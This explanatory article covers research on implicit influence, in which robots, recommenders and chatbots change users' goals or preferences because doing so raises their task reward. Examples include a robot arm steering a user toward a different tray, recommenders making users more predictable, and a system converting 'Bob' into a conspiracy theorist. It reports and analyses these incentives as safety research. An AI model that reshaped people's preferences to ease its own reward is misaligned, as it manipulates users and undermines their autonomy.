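# How AI systems change what their users want without being rewarded for persuasion

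## What implicit influence is and how it differs from persuasion

Implicit influence is a change in a person's goals, preferences or beliefs caused by an AI system whose reward (the score its designers built it to maximise) contains nothing about changing people. It can arise wherever a system works with a person over many steps, because the system earns less reward when it helps someone who wants something other than what it is working towards. Researchers have looked for it in assistive robots, recommender systems (the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user) and chatbots. The clearest demonstrations come from robotics, where the whole interaction is simple enough to describe completely.

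*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes one such case. A user and a robot share control of a robot arm, which has to put an object into one of three trays. Only one tray has enough room, which the robot's sensors detect but the user does not notice. The user steers towards a full tray, the robot pulls the arm towards the one with space, and the user ends up wanting that tray too. The robot was rewarded for getting the object to the right place with little effort and for departing as little as possible from the user's commands, not for changing the user's mind. The user was a computer model of a person, so the case shows that an ordinary task reward can lead to such a change, but not how often this happens to people.

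### The parts of the system

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. For a robot arm moving an object to a tray, the score might rise as the object nears the tray and fall with wasted motion. Engineers use reward functions both to set a system's goal and to model a person. When modeling a person, they treat the person's choices as rough attempts to score well on the person's own reward function, which they usually assume is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that this assumption is unrealistic, since people's preferences change and the AI system may itself change them.

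A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An action that lowers reward now may raise it later, so a system compares policies by their expected total reward over the next $H$ steps, $r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is called the optimisation horizon. A firm tug on the arm in the first second may be a poor move for $H = 1$ and a good one for $H = 100$, if it prevents a long tug-of-war.

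Some systems find a policy by planning, which means using a model of how the world responds to calculate ahead. Others find it by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines a reinforcement learning system as one that receives a reward function and a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less, and learns the policy with the highest expected total reward. Tian and colleagues combined the two approaches by training their robot through trial and error inside a model of the arm and its user. Trial and error can find a strategy that nobody has thought of. If changing the user's goal happens to raise the total reward, training will tend to favour actions that change it.

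In shared autonomy, the user's commands and the robot's own plan jointly determine the movement. The simplest version is a weighted average,

$$u = \alpha\, u_R + (1-\alpha)\, u_H,$$

where $u_H$ is the user's command, $u_R$ is the robot's and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share. Tian and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$. If the user pushes forward and to the left while the robot pushes forward and to the right just as hard, the sideways parts cancel and the arm goes straight ahead. The user sees the arm drift off the line of her own command, and she can learn something from the drift.

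A person working with a robot has an internal model, which consists of her current beliefs about the robot, the world and the task, and what she currently wants. People's internal models are often wrong at first. For example, a newcomer might expect a heavy robot arm to respond faster than it does, or not know that she likes something until she tries it. A person's learning dynamics are the rule by which her internal model changes after each new observation. The person observes the robot's movements, so they affect what she learns whether or not anyone planned it.

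### Explicit and implicit influence

Tian and colleagues built robots of both kinds, and the difference is visible in the rewards. One robot had the job of teaching people how the arm behaves. Its reward was

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the user's current understanding of the arm's physics and $\theta^*$ is the true physics, so the first term rewards the robot whenever the user's understanding becomes more accurate. The second term penalises overriding the user. This is explicit influence because the reward depends directly on the user's state of mind. Explicit influence includes teaching, and also advertising when a system is rewarded for changing what people want.

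In the tray case, the reward formula drops the term for the user's internal model. It still penalizes overriding the user, and now also penalizes effort and the arm's distance from the tray with room. The user's goal isn't in the formula, but it still affects the reward. As long as the user steers towards a full tray, the robot must either override her or let the task fail, and it loses reward either way. Once she wants the tray with room, the conflict disappears. Tian and colleagues describe the resulting influence as emergent. Their study with ten live participants tested only the teaching robot.

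Roboticists often use "influence" in a slightly different sense. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for intentional change, where a robot shifts a person's behaviour in a way that helps the robot complete its task. Their standard example is an autonomous car that edges into a lane so that the driver behind brakes. Influence that is intentional in this sense can also be implicit. Sagheb and colleagues observe that influential actions arise naturally when a robot optimises its reward in a game with a person, so a designer need not have asked for them.

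Their definition leaves out changes that don't increase the robot's reward. For example, if cars that keep cutting in make human drivers more aggressive over the years, that doesn't increase any car's reward. Implicit influence as defined above includes both these by-products and the changes that do increase reward, but an auditor has reason to treat them differently. Better optimisation will tend to produce more of the changes that increase reward, but it may produce more or less of a by-product.

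In plenty of current work, the influence is deliberate. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that steer a person into situations where the person's next move reveals their goal. This is explicit influence on behaviour, and it doesn't require the goal to change.

In the everyday sense, persuasion involves a speaker who hopes that a listener will come to believe something. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion more broadly, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. Their definition is meant to cover cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not intend to convince anyone of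 that. Under this definition, some persuasion is also implicit influence. Implicit influence still differs from everyday persuasion because nobody has to want the change, and it need not involve argument or even words, as in the tray case, where the arm only moves.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a real user begins the session steering towards the left tray and ends it steering towards the right one, where the robot was heading. A log of the movements would show the change of direction but not what happened to the user. There are at least four possible explanations.

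She may still want the left tray and be going along only because fighting the arm is tiring. If so, she would steer left again once the robot's share of the control was turned off. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on older research on persuasion, note that people can appear persuaded without any lasting change in what they do. Sagheb and colleagues found something similar when people interacted repeatedly with robots that used standard methods of influence. The methods worked in the first few interactions, but then people adapted and began to avoid or ignore the robot. A change in behavior that wears off like this is weak evidence that a person's goals changed.

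She may instead have learnt a fact, because the pull of the arm made her look and she saw that the left tray was full. She still wants a tray with room, and only her belief about which tray has room has changed. If the left tray were emptied and she saw this, she would probably go back to it. Most people would call this good assistance, although a label reading "full" would have worked too. The simulated case is different, even though its story also starts from a user who has not noticed the full trays. The simulated user never finds out that they are full. Under the learning rules that Tian and colleagues gave it, its goal changes in response to the arm's movements, and the rules don't take into account how full a tray is.

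A third possibility is that she has changed a subgoal. Few people care about trays for their own sake. The left tray was a way to clear the table, but the right tray works just as well, and the arm makes the right one easier to reach. She can switch without learning anything new about either tray, and if someone tells her that the left one is now free, she may well not care. Russell describes human action as layered, so that a person commits to writing an essay, then to writing its introduction, and so on down to single keystrokes. Tian and colleagues concede in a footnote that their simulation can be read this way, with the person's real reward fixed and only the subgoals changing. They add that robots will commonly fail to represent the whole hierarchy, so a robot may mistake a change of plan for a change of values.

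The last possibility is that what she ultimately wants has changed. Say she kept her medicines in the left tray because she liked her own order and disliked having others arrange her things. After some weeks with an arm that always pulls to the right, she no longer cares about that order and wants things wherever the arm puts them fastest. Emptying the left tray would not make her want her old order again, and neither would anything else about the trays. This kind of change raises the hardest ethical questions and is also the hardest to establish, and the tray simulation does not demonstrate it.

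The formal models mostly do not separate these cases. Tian and colleagues use the same symbol, $\theta_H$, for beliefs about physics, preferences and goals. Carroll and colleagues speak of a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. This is mathematically convenient because the same equations apply to every case. But an auditor who sees the parameter change still has to find out which of these things changed, by switching the robot off, emptying the tray or asking the user.

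The boundaries can also blur over time. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, stress that behaviour can come before a preference and help to form it. Somebody who goes along with the arm for a month may end up preferring what she has been doing. When a robot learns a user's preference and adjusts its behaviour to suit, the adjustment would then change what the user does and, in turn, what she likes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat preference change as an externality of changing behaviour, a side effect that whoever set out to change the behaviour doesn't take into account.

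Franklin and Ashton expect the risk to be higher with robots than with screens, because a physical body triggers people's responses to social pressure. They cite studies in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. These findings concern behaviour, and don't show that any behaviour a robot induces results in new preferences. A driver who brakes for a merging car doesn't come to like braking as a result. The weaker claim that repeated compliance sometimes turns into a preference is plausible, and would be reason enough to monitor compliance.

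### Where the concern came from

Implicit influence became a subject in AI safety through an argument about social media. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered an algorithm that selects content to maximise clicks. Such an algorithm can show people what they already like, but Russell pointed out that it can also change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, then show them what they will predictably click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm needs only a reward for clicks and some means of affecting users, not a political aim. In a later essay, Russell worried more generally that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The tray case is a small and fairly benign example of this.

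Russell also wrote as though this were already happening. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. The post argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be obscured by noise and by the much larger gain from serving the tastes people already have. It also distinguished changing preferences from giving information. A user who discovers a new video channel and then watches its follow-ups has not necessarily come to want anything different. One reply pointed to Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, which suggested that at least one platform had tried a method that takes later rewards into account. This bears on whether a system could have an incentive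 to change its users, but it is not evidence that users changed.

It is hard to tell whether a system has changed its users. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a system that repeatedly learns from behaviour and acts on what it has learnt. Its predictions improve, perhaps because it has learnt about its users, because the users have changed for reasons of their own, or because it has trained them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Ashton and Franklin's slides for the paper describe one way this training could happen unplanned. A recommender favours popular items, people come to like what they see often, and their tastes converge on a narrow and predictable range. The slides also cite a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered people's recorded answers to questions about their views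 and found that many then shifted their views to match the false record.

The same ambiguity affects the robot arm. After ten minutes, the robot's estimate of the user's goal agrees with the user's commands. The robot may have learned what the user wanted, or it may have steered the user towards its estimate, and the final record can be the same in both cases. More data of this kind does not help, because it all comes from a person the robot has already affected. An auditor needs some idea of what the user would have chosen if the robot had done nothing.

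Users may welcome even a proven change in their preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people want some changes in their own preferences, whether or not a recommender caused them. Other changes may fit what *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) classifies as manipulation or coercion.

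Anyone who designs or audits such a system therefore has several tasks that depend on one another. The first is to understand how a plain task reward leads to influence, and then to check whether the system's training objective rewards it. The next is to measure whether people actually change, first with assistive robots and then with recommenders and chatbots. Where people do change, someone must judge whether the change is manipulative and work out what consent to it could mean. The last task is to choose an objective that limits influence without making the system useless.

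## How a robot rewarded only for the task comes to change its user's goal

A planning robot will change its user's goal if its model of the user predicts that the goal can change and its reward is higher after the change. Tian and colleagues built the prediction by fitting a model of how a user learns. The higher reward, which they did not design, came from the term in an ordinary assistance reward that penalises the robot for overriding the user.

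### The user's goal as part of the state

A planner scores actions by how they change the state, its description of the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, the state usually contains the positions of the arm and the objects around it. Tian and colleagues added the user's internal model, so the state became $s = (x, \theta_H)$, where $x$ is the physical situation and $\theta_H$ is whatever the user currently believes or wants. In the tray simulation, $\theta_H$ is a probability for each of the three trays. The planner then treats the user's goal much like the arm's position, as another quantity its actions can change.

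The planner also has to predict the user's commands. Tian and colleagues assumed that she is noisily optimal, meaning that she usually picks good commands for her current goal and sometimes picks worse ones:

$$P(u_H \mid x;\theta_H) \propto e^{\,Q_H(x,u_H;\theta_H)} .$$

Here $Q_H$ is the total reward, by her own standards, that she can expect if she gives the command $u_H$ now and acts as well as she can afterwards. If $Q_H$ is one point higher for one command than for another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to give it.

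This user is simpler than a real one in two ways. She plans as if her current internal model were right, without allowing for anything she might learn later. She also reacts to where the arm is without considering whether the robot moved it. Tian and colleagues say this second simplification fits people who are unaware of how the robot guides them. The assumption matters because a user who knows that the robot is pulling can attribute the arm's drift to the robot and has no need to revise her goal.

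The remaining piece is the rule by which she changes, her learning dynamics:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}) .$$

Her next internal model depends on her initial one, everything she has seen so far and every command she has given. The robot's commands do not appear in the formula, but they influence $\theta_H$ by helping to determine the positions $x$.

### Fitting the learning rule to data

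Cognitive scientists have proposed several forms for $f_L$. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, to approximate the rule from demonstrations without committing to any of these forms. At each step, the transformer receives the state, the user's command and the resulting state, and estimates her current internal model.

The demonstrations contain no record of what the user believed or wanted, so the estimates have nothing to match directly. The fitting procedure scores them by how probable they make the commands that she actually gave. It searches for the network weights $\phi$ and the starting model $\theta_H^0$ that maximise

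$$\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \; \sum_{t} \log P(u_H^t \mid x^t; \theta_H^t), \qquad \text{with } \theta_H^{t+1} = f_L^{\phi}(\theta_H^0, x^{0:t+1}, u_H^{0:t}) .$$

If a user steers left for two seconds and then right, her commands are easier to explain if the estimated goal also moves from left to right. Tian and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations in each simulated environment, with the robot acting at random so that the data covered many ways of pushing the user.

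Computing these probabilities is expensive. Every new value of $\theta_H$ gives the user a new goal, and working out $Q_H$ for it would ordinarily mean solving a whole planning problem at every step of every demonstration. Tian and colleagues got round this with a linear-quadratic approximation. It treats the arm's motion as linear, $x^{t+1} = Ax^t + Bu_H^t$, and the user's reward as quadratic, $-x^\top Q x - u_H^\top R u_H$. With $x$ measured from her goal, the matrix $Q$ sets how much she minds being away from it, and $R$ sets how much she minds effort. Control theory has an exact solution for this case. Her best command is $u_H^* = -Kx$, where

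$$K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad P = A^\top P A - A^\top P B K + Q ,$$

and $P$ sums up the costs still to come.

In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, where $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ all equal 1, $K$ is about 0.62, so the user closes about 62 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. If she minds effort ten times as much, she closes only about 27 per cent. An observer can therefore learn something about her goal from the direction of her commands and about her distaste for effort from their size. The formula is also differentiable, which is necessary for training the transformer.

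Mistaken assumptions about the user distort the learned rule. Tian and colleagues warn that if, for example, a person is short-sighted rather than noisily optimal, the transformer will learn parameters that compensate for the error. The robot could then influence her in unintended ways.

### The teaching reward and the assistance reward

The same planner can run a robot that teaches or a robot that assists. Only the reward differs:

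$$\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{teach}} &= -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2 \\
r_{\text{assist}} &= -(x-\theta^*)^\top Q\,(x-\theta^*) - u^\top R\,u - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

In the teaching reward, $\theta^*$ is the arm's true physics. In the assistance reward, $\theta^*$ is the position of the tray that has room, and the first two terms are the penalties for distance and effort. Only the teaching reward contains $\theta_H$.

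The assistance reward depends on the user's goal through its last term, the penalty for overriding her. Because the executed command is $u = 0.5\,u_R + 0.5\,u_H$, the gap $u - u_H$ is half the difference between the robot's command and hers. Without this term, the robot could produce whatever movement earned the most reward by setting $u_R = 2u - u_H$, as long as its commands could be that large, and the user's goal would make no difference to its reward. The term penalizes every correction in proportion to the square of the disagreement, and the penalty falls to zero once she steers for the right tray herself.

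A penalty on overriding the user protects her control in one sense, but it also gives the robot a reason to change her goal. Apart from limits on the robot's strength, it is the only thing in this reward that does so. Tian and colleagues expected this result, writing that the best policy "should automatically influence the human's internal model if it yields higher reward".

### What happened in the simulations

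Tian and colleagues tried the assistance reward on two simulated tasks. The first, Goal Influence, is the tray case. In the second, Preference Influence, the user wants to pick up a cup and at first prefers to move the gripper to it in a straight line. The robot has the information that straight-line grasps tend to fail, and that moving above the cup first and then straight down works more often. In this task, the user's preference for how the arm moves, represented by the weights $Q$ and $R$, can change, but her destination stays the same.

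They compared four robots on each task. Learning Assist planned with the transformer's version of the user's learning rule. Oracle planned with the true rule, which was available because the user was a program. Static Assist planned as if the user's goal or preference would never change, and Random altered the user's commands at random.

Learning Assist put in more effort early on, pushing against the user while her goal differed from its own. Her goal then changed, which left the robot less to correct and lowered the task cost. Static Assist never pushed hard enough to change the user's goal. Their goals still differed, and the task cost mounted until the robot, in the words of Tian and colleagues, "gives up" and executes her command unchanged. Since the executed command was always half hers and half the robot's, the robot's own command must by then have matched hers.

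The comparison with Static Assist makes the early burst of effort informative, because the two robots had the same task and reward but differed in whether they allowed for a user who learns. The burst alone would not prove much, since any robot might work hardest at the start, when the arm is furthest from the tray.

How much this says about people depends on how the simulated users learned. One type, the Bayesian learner, held a belief $b$ about its own goal and updated it by

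$$b^{t+1}(\theta_H) \propto P(u^t \mid x^t, \theta_H)\; b^t(\theta_H),$$

where $u^t$ is the command that the arm executed, including the robot's half. This user takes a movement that the robot helped to make as evidence of what it wants itself. The other type, the gradient learner, shifts its internal model a small step in whichever direction makes the executed command more probable. People may sometimes draw conclusions about themselves like this, but the simulations assume it and so can't be evidence for it.

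Tian and colleagues also assumed that the robot "knows best", meaning that it always had the right tray or path. They acknowledge that the person's real reward may have stayed fixed while only subgoals changed. The simulations show only that if users update their goals in roughly this way, a robot that can predict those updates will make use of them, even if its designers don't ask it to.

### A small calculation

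The numbers in this example are invented. Tray A is full and tray B has room. The user gives tray B a probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9 against it. Each step in which the robot pushes towards B triples those odds. A Bayesian learner would also triple them if the movement were three times as likely to come from someone who wanted B as from someone who wanted A. The probability rises to 0.25 after one push, 0.5 after two and 0.75 after three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward for each step it pushes, until the user favours B and steers there herself. It loses 10 if the task fails. Twenty steps remain, and the robot decides at the start whether to push or to let her control the arm.

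Two robots have the same reward and face the same user. The first treats her as fixed, so it predicts that she will still favour A at the last step. It expects a penalty of 20 for pushing and 10 for failing, so it gives up. The second models her learning and expects to push three times for a total penalty of 3, so it pushes.

The answer depends on how easily the user changes her mind. If each push multiplied the odds by only 1.2, she would need 13 pushes to favour B, and even the robot that models her learning would do better to let the task fail. A stubborn user therefore has some protection, because changing her mind takes too many pushes to be worthwhile for the robot.

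However, the fixed-user robot isn't always harmless. It can change the user's goal as a by-product of doing its job, even though its model doesn't include learning. If only eight steps remained, it would predict a cost of 8 for pushing, which is less than 10, so it would push, and the user would still change goals after three steps. It would also push with all twenty steps left if the failure cost were above 20.

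The calculation gives the same result when the robot is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that B has room when it is full, the predicted costs are still 3 and 10, and the robot pushes the user towards a tray with no room for her object.

### When to expect the effect

The effect can occur only if the person changes in response to what she observes and the system's return (its total reward) depends on what she does. The system must also be able to account for how its actions change her when it plans, or to discover this by chance during training.

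Sagheb and colleagues require something close to the first two conditions. They say influence occurs only where the robot's performance depends on the person's actions and the person is willing to change those actions in response to the robot. The robot's ability to plan a change or stumble on it matters when the change raises the reward. By-products like the one in the eight-step example need only a person who changes and a robot that happens to push her.

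Recent work suggests that people do adapt in this way, at least in how they share a movement with a robot. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) had 30 people follow a path on a screen while wearing a wrist exoskeleton, a powered brace that moves with the wrist. The controller kept estimating how each person traded accuracy against effort, and it planned its own force a short way ahead. Participants adapted to the robot, and the experimenters could shift their behaviour by adjusting one parameter, which set how strongly the robot tried to reduce the person's effort. Because the screen showed everyone the path to follow, the experiments did not test whether the robot could change people's goals. The robot's objective also explicitly included the person's effort, so it was not rewarded only for the task.

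A task reward does not always produce much influence either. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a paper on training AI teammates to work with partners they have never met, argues that the task reward alone may not reliably lead to coordinated behaviour. It adds a term that explicitly rewards an agent for influencing its teammates through actions that give them an opening to follow up. There would be little reason to reward useful influence separately if it always emerged by itself.

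### Influence without an explicit model of the person

Most robots that influence people have a model of the person. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes the common approach as modelling the person's reward and then optimising for actions that steer her towards states where she is likely to do what the robot needs. Several experiments show that robots can also influence people without such a model, so auditors can't rely on looking for one.

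In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot repeatedly meets the same partner or opponent. After each encounter, a neural network compresses it into eight numbers, from which a second network predicts how the next encounter will go and what reward the robot will get. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean, but they come to represent the other party's strategy because this helps predict the next encounter. The robot then learns a policy that maximises its reward over all future encounters.

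In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle, and its reward depended only on how close it got. Between rounds, the target moved clockwise if the robot had finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it had finished outside. A version of the robot that maximised reward only within the current round reached the target accurately each time. The full version learned to overshoot or stop short, which kept the target near its starting point and earned it more reward, even though it was never directly rewarded for influencing where the target went. The two versions performed the same in the other simulations, where all of the other party's strategies were equally good for the robot, as we would expect if the effect depends on the system having something to gain.

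Xie and colleagues also had two real robot arms play air hockey. The blocking robot stopped 91 per cent of the last 100 shots and drew its opponent into shooting left 41 per cent of the time, whereas shots against the version that looked only at the current round were evenly spread. This case is less clean because the reward included a bonus for blocks on the left. The opponent was also a robot with a fixed rule for changing its aim. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test the influence on people, but the policy was too brittle because it blocked with the edges of the paddle, which failed more often when people shot imperfectly.

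Sagheb and colleagues later extended this kind of method so that the robot also tracks changes in how a person responds. In one of their simulations, a robot and a simulated person each reached towards one of three objects, and the robot earned reward when both reached towards the same one. A robot using an earlier method of this kind cycled through all three objects. With the extended method, the person frequently picked the object that the robot preferred.

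Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested influence on real people. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on stored records, without new trial and error. Here the records came from pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about making soup together. In some games, a player put down a plate they had picked up by mistake. In others, a player noticed a plate nearby, abandoned what they were doing and served the soup. The algorithm can combine these events. It assigns value to having a plate near the partner, because serving often follows, and then to putting a plate there. The trained agent put a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. No game in the data contained the whole sequence, and this agent had no component that represented its partner's strategy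 or goals.

In that task, the reward doubled when the human partner delivered the soup, so it was defined partly by what the person did. Other tasks came closer to implicit influence, because the reward doubled for any soup made only from tomatoes. Hong and colleagues trained an agent on these tasks that also inferred its partner's current strategy from recent play. The agent learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then to return to its own work.

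Ten people played with the trained agents. Hong and colleagues also paired the agents in the blocking experiment with a program that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. With this program, the agents that had done best with people did about as well as the rest, so their advantage had come through their partners' behaviour. This does not show that anyone came to prefer tomatoes. Games lasted 400 steps, and a change of strategy during a game may just have been a sensible response to a blocked path. Hong and colleagues add that an agent with the wrong objective or an inaccurate model of the world could make people perform worse.

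An even simpler procedure can influence people. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 people to make a bar on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse or touching the screen. The bar's height depended on the person's action and on a hidden action by a machine, which was programmed to minimise a different quantity. The machine's action was always a fixed multiple of the person's. The machine tried two slightly different multiples, compared the results, and adjusted the multiple in the direction that lowered its own quantity. After repeated adjustments, people's actions had moved to the point that minimised the machine's quantity, which left them with a taller bar. They were still responding well to the bar they saw. The machine had no estimate of what people wanted and found by trial and error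 how its multiple affected the result. The participants' instructions stayed the same throughout, so only their actions changed, not their goal. Still, an auditor who finds no model of the user in a system has not ruled out influence.

### Users who are still finding out what they like

In the tray case, the designers decided in advance which tray was right. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot judged by how much the user enjoys the results, while she is still learning what she enjoys. A multi-armed bandit is a problem with several options, or arms, each with an unknown average payoff. The options might be ways of arranging a desk. In each round, the user suggests one, the robot carries out that one or a different one, and she finds out how much she likes the result. The robot sees her suggestions but not her enjoyment, which it is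 supposed to maximise.

Such a robot influences what she believes about her own tastes, because it decides what she gets to try. In one variant, the robot decides each round whether to act itself or let her act. The trained policy first tried options on her behalf, which gave her a good idea of what each was like. Then it let her choose, and after that it kept to the option her choices suggested she preferred. The policy began with this exploration only when the robot's model accounted for her learning, and the robot was not rewarded for teaching her. Her actual tastes are fixed in this setup, so the robot influences her by helping her discover them, which most users would probably welcome.

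A robot that ignores her learning can still influence what she comes to prefer. Suppose she tries a new desk layout once, has a bad morning and goes back to the old one. A robot that treats her choices as settled preferences will set up the old layout every day as her favourite. She never tries the new one again, so her later choices seem to confirm the robot's estimate. Chan and colleagues proved that the user and robot can stay stuck with a worse option forever if the user always picks what has looked best so far and the robot always picks what she has chosen most often.

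Chan and colleagues also measured the damage in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each with a reward of 0 or 1. One simulated user picked the option that looked best nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. A robot with the correct model of her learning raised her total reward by 2.13 on average. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made occasional mistakes lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five types of learner they simulated, help based on that mistaken assumption was worse than no help.

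The best learners were not always the easiest to assist. A user who repeats an option after a good result and switches after every disappointment does badly alone, because she keeps abandoning good options. But each of her suggestions shows whether she liked the last result. When a robot could use this information, her expected loss compared with always choosing the best option fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

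All of this assumes that the designers know how the user learns, but they don't know this about real people. A robot that allowed for some form of learning generally did better than one that assumed the user already knew what she wanted. But every wrong model of learning that Chan and colleagues tried left the user who explores one time in ten worse off than she would be with no robot.

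## Checking whether a training objective rewards changing the user

Before building a system, a designer can check on paper whether its objective rewards changing the user. The check requires the objective, a model of how the user might change, and a description of how she would have developed if the system had done nothing. The designer works out the best policies for the objective and sees whether all of them leave the user different from how she would have been otherwise. Carroll and colleagues wrote the definitions for this check and tried them on examples small enough to solve by hand.

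### A model in which the reward function can change

Engineers usually describe a task with many steps as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

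$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle .$$

$\Theta$ contains every cognitive state the person could be in, and each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now describes changes in both the person and the world, so one action can both move the arm and change the person using it. Tian and colleagues' planner already modeled both kinds of change. The DR-MDP also lets the score for a movement depend on the user's cognitive state.

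Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by all of these reward functions, as sometimes happens. Someone must then choose an objective $U(\xi)$, which gives a single score to a whole trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states, actions and cognitive states.

The no-action baseline comes from a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that does nothing at every step. Under this policy the person may still change for reasons of her own. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of her cognitive states. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it makes some sequences more or less likely than they would have been:

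$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) .$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every optimal policy. If one optimal policy matches the baseline, the designer could choose it without doing worse on the objective. By this definition, a robot influences a user whether it gives her a new habit or stops her from outgrowing an old one.

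The tray calculation from the previous section can serve as a test. If the robot doesn't push, the user keeps favouring the full tray. Three pushes reduce the robot's reward by 3 but avoid a loss of 10, so every best policy pushes, and the objective creates an influence incentive. With the more stubborn user, who needed 13 pushes, the best policy lets the task fail and the incentive disappears. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so a designer who examines only the formula can get the wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check for a range of plausible users.

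"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If the arm averages the user's and the robot's commands equally, a robot that sends a command of zero halves every movement the user makes. Copying her command lets the arm do what she asked, which is closer to what we mean by leaving her alone. Inaction is harder to define for recommenders, because they have to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, since a site that ranks by votes would show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They advise more caution about influence wherever the baseline is hard to define.

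### Which version of the person does the scoring

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. By Bob's original preferences, showing him the content scores −100 and doing nothing scores 0. Seeing the content also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops showing it, he reverts to his original preferences.

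Suppose the system counts each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Showing him the content at every one of $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2) .$$

Converting Bob gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. At two steps, leaving him alone does equally well, so there is no influence incentive under the definition. With three or more steps, every best policy converts him.

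This way of counting is called real-time reward. Two other common objectives differ from it only in which version of the person does the scoring. If $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, the three objectives are:

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{real-time}} &= \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t) \\
U_{\text{final}} &= \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H) \\
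U_{\text{initial}} &= \textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)
\end{aligned}$$

A recommender that learns from clicks by reinforcement learning maximises something similar to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with, so the earlier Bob's preferences don't count. It rewards converting him even when the horizon is a single step, because the converted Bob scores the step that converted him at +100. The argument for judging in retrospect is that people often understand their own interests better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual training of chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them.

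Initial reward can still favor influencing Bob, even though later changes in him can't alter how outcomes are scored. If he starts with his original preferences, the best policy leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he drifts back by chance, it converts him again, against what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences afresh every month may not help, because a locked-in Bob would report the same preferences each time.

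Optimizing for initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10. Under his initial preferences, those same steps score highly, so the best policy under initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, however much he dislikes it. Under final reward, the best policy encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that he wants to be a poet again when his preferences are used to score the whole trajectory.

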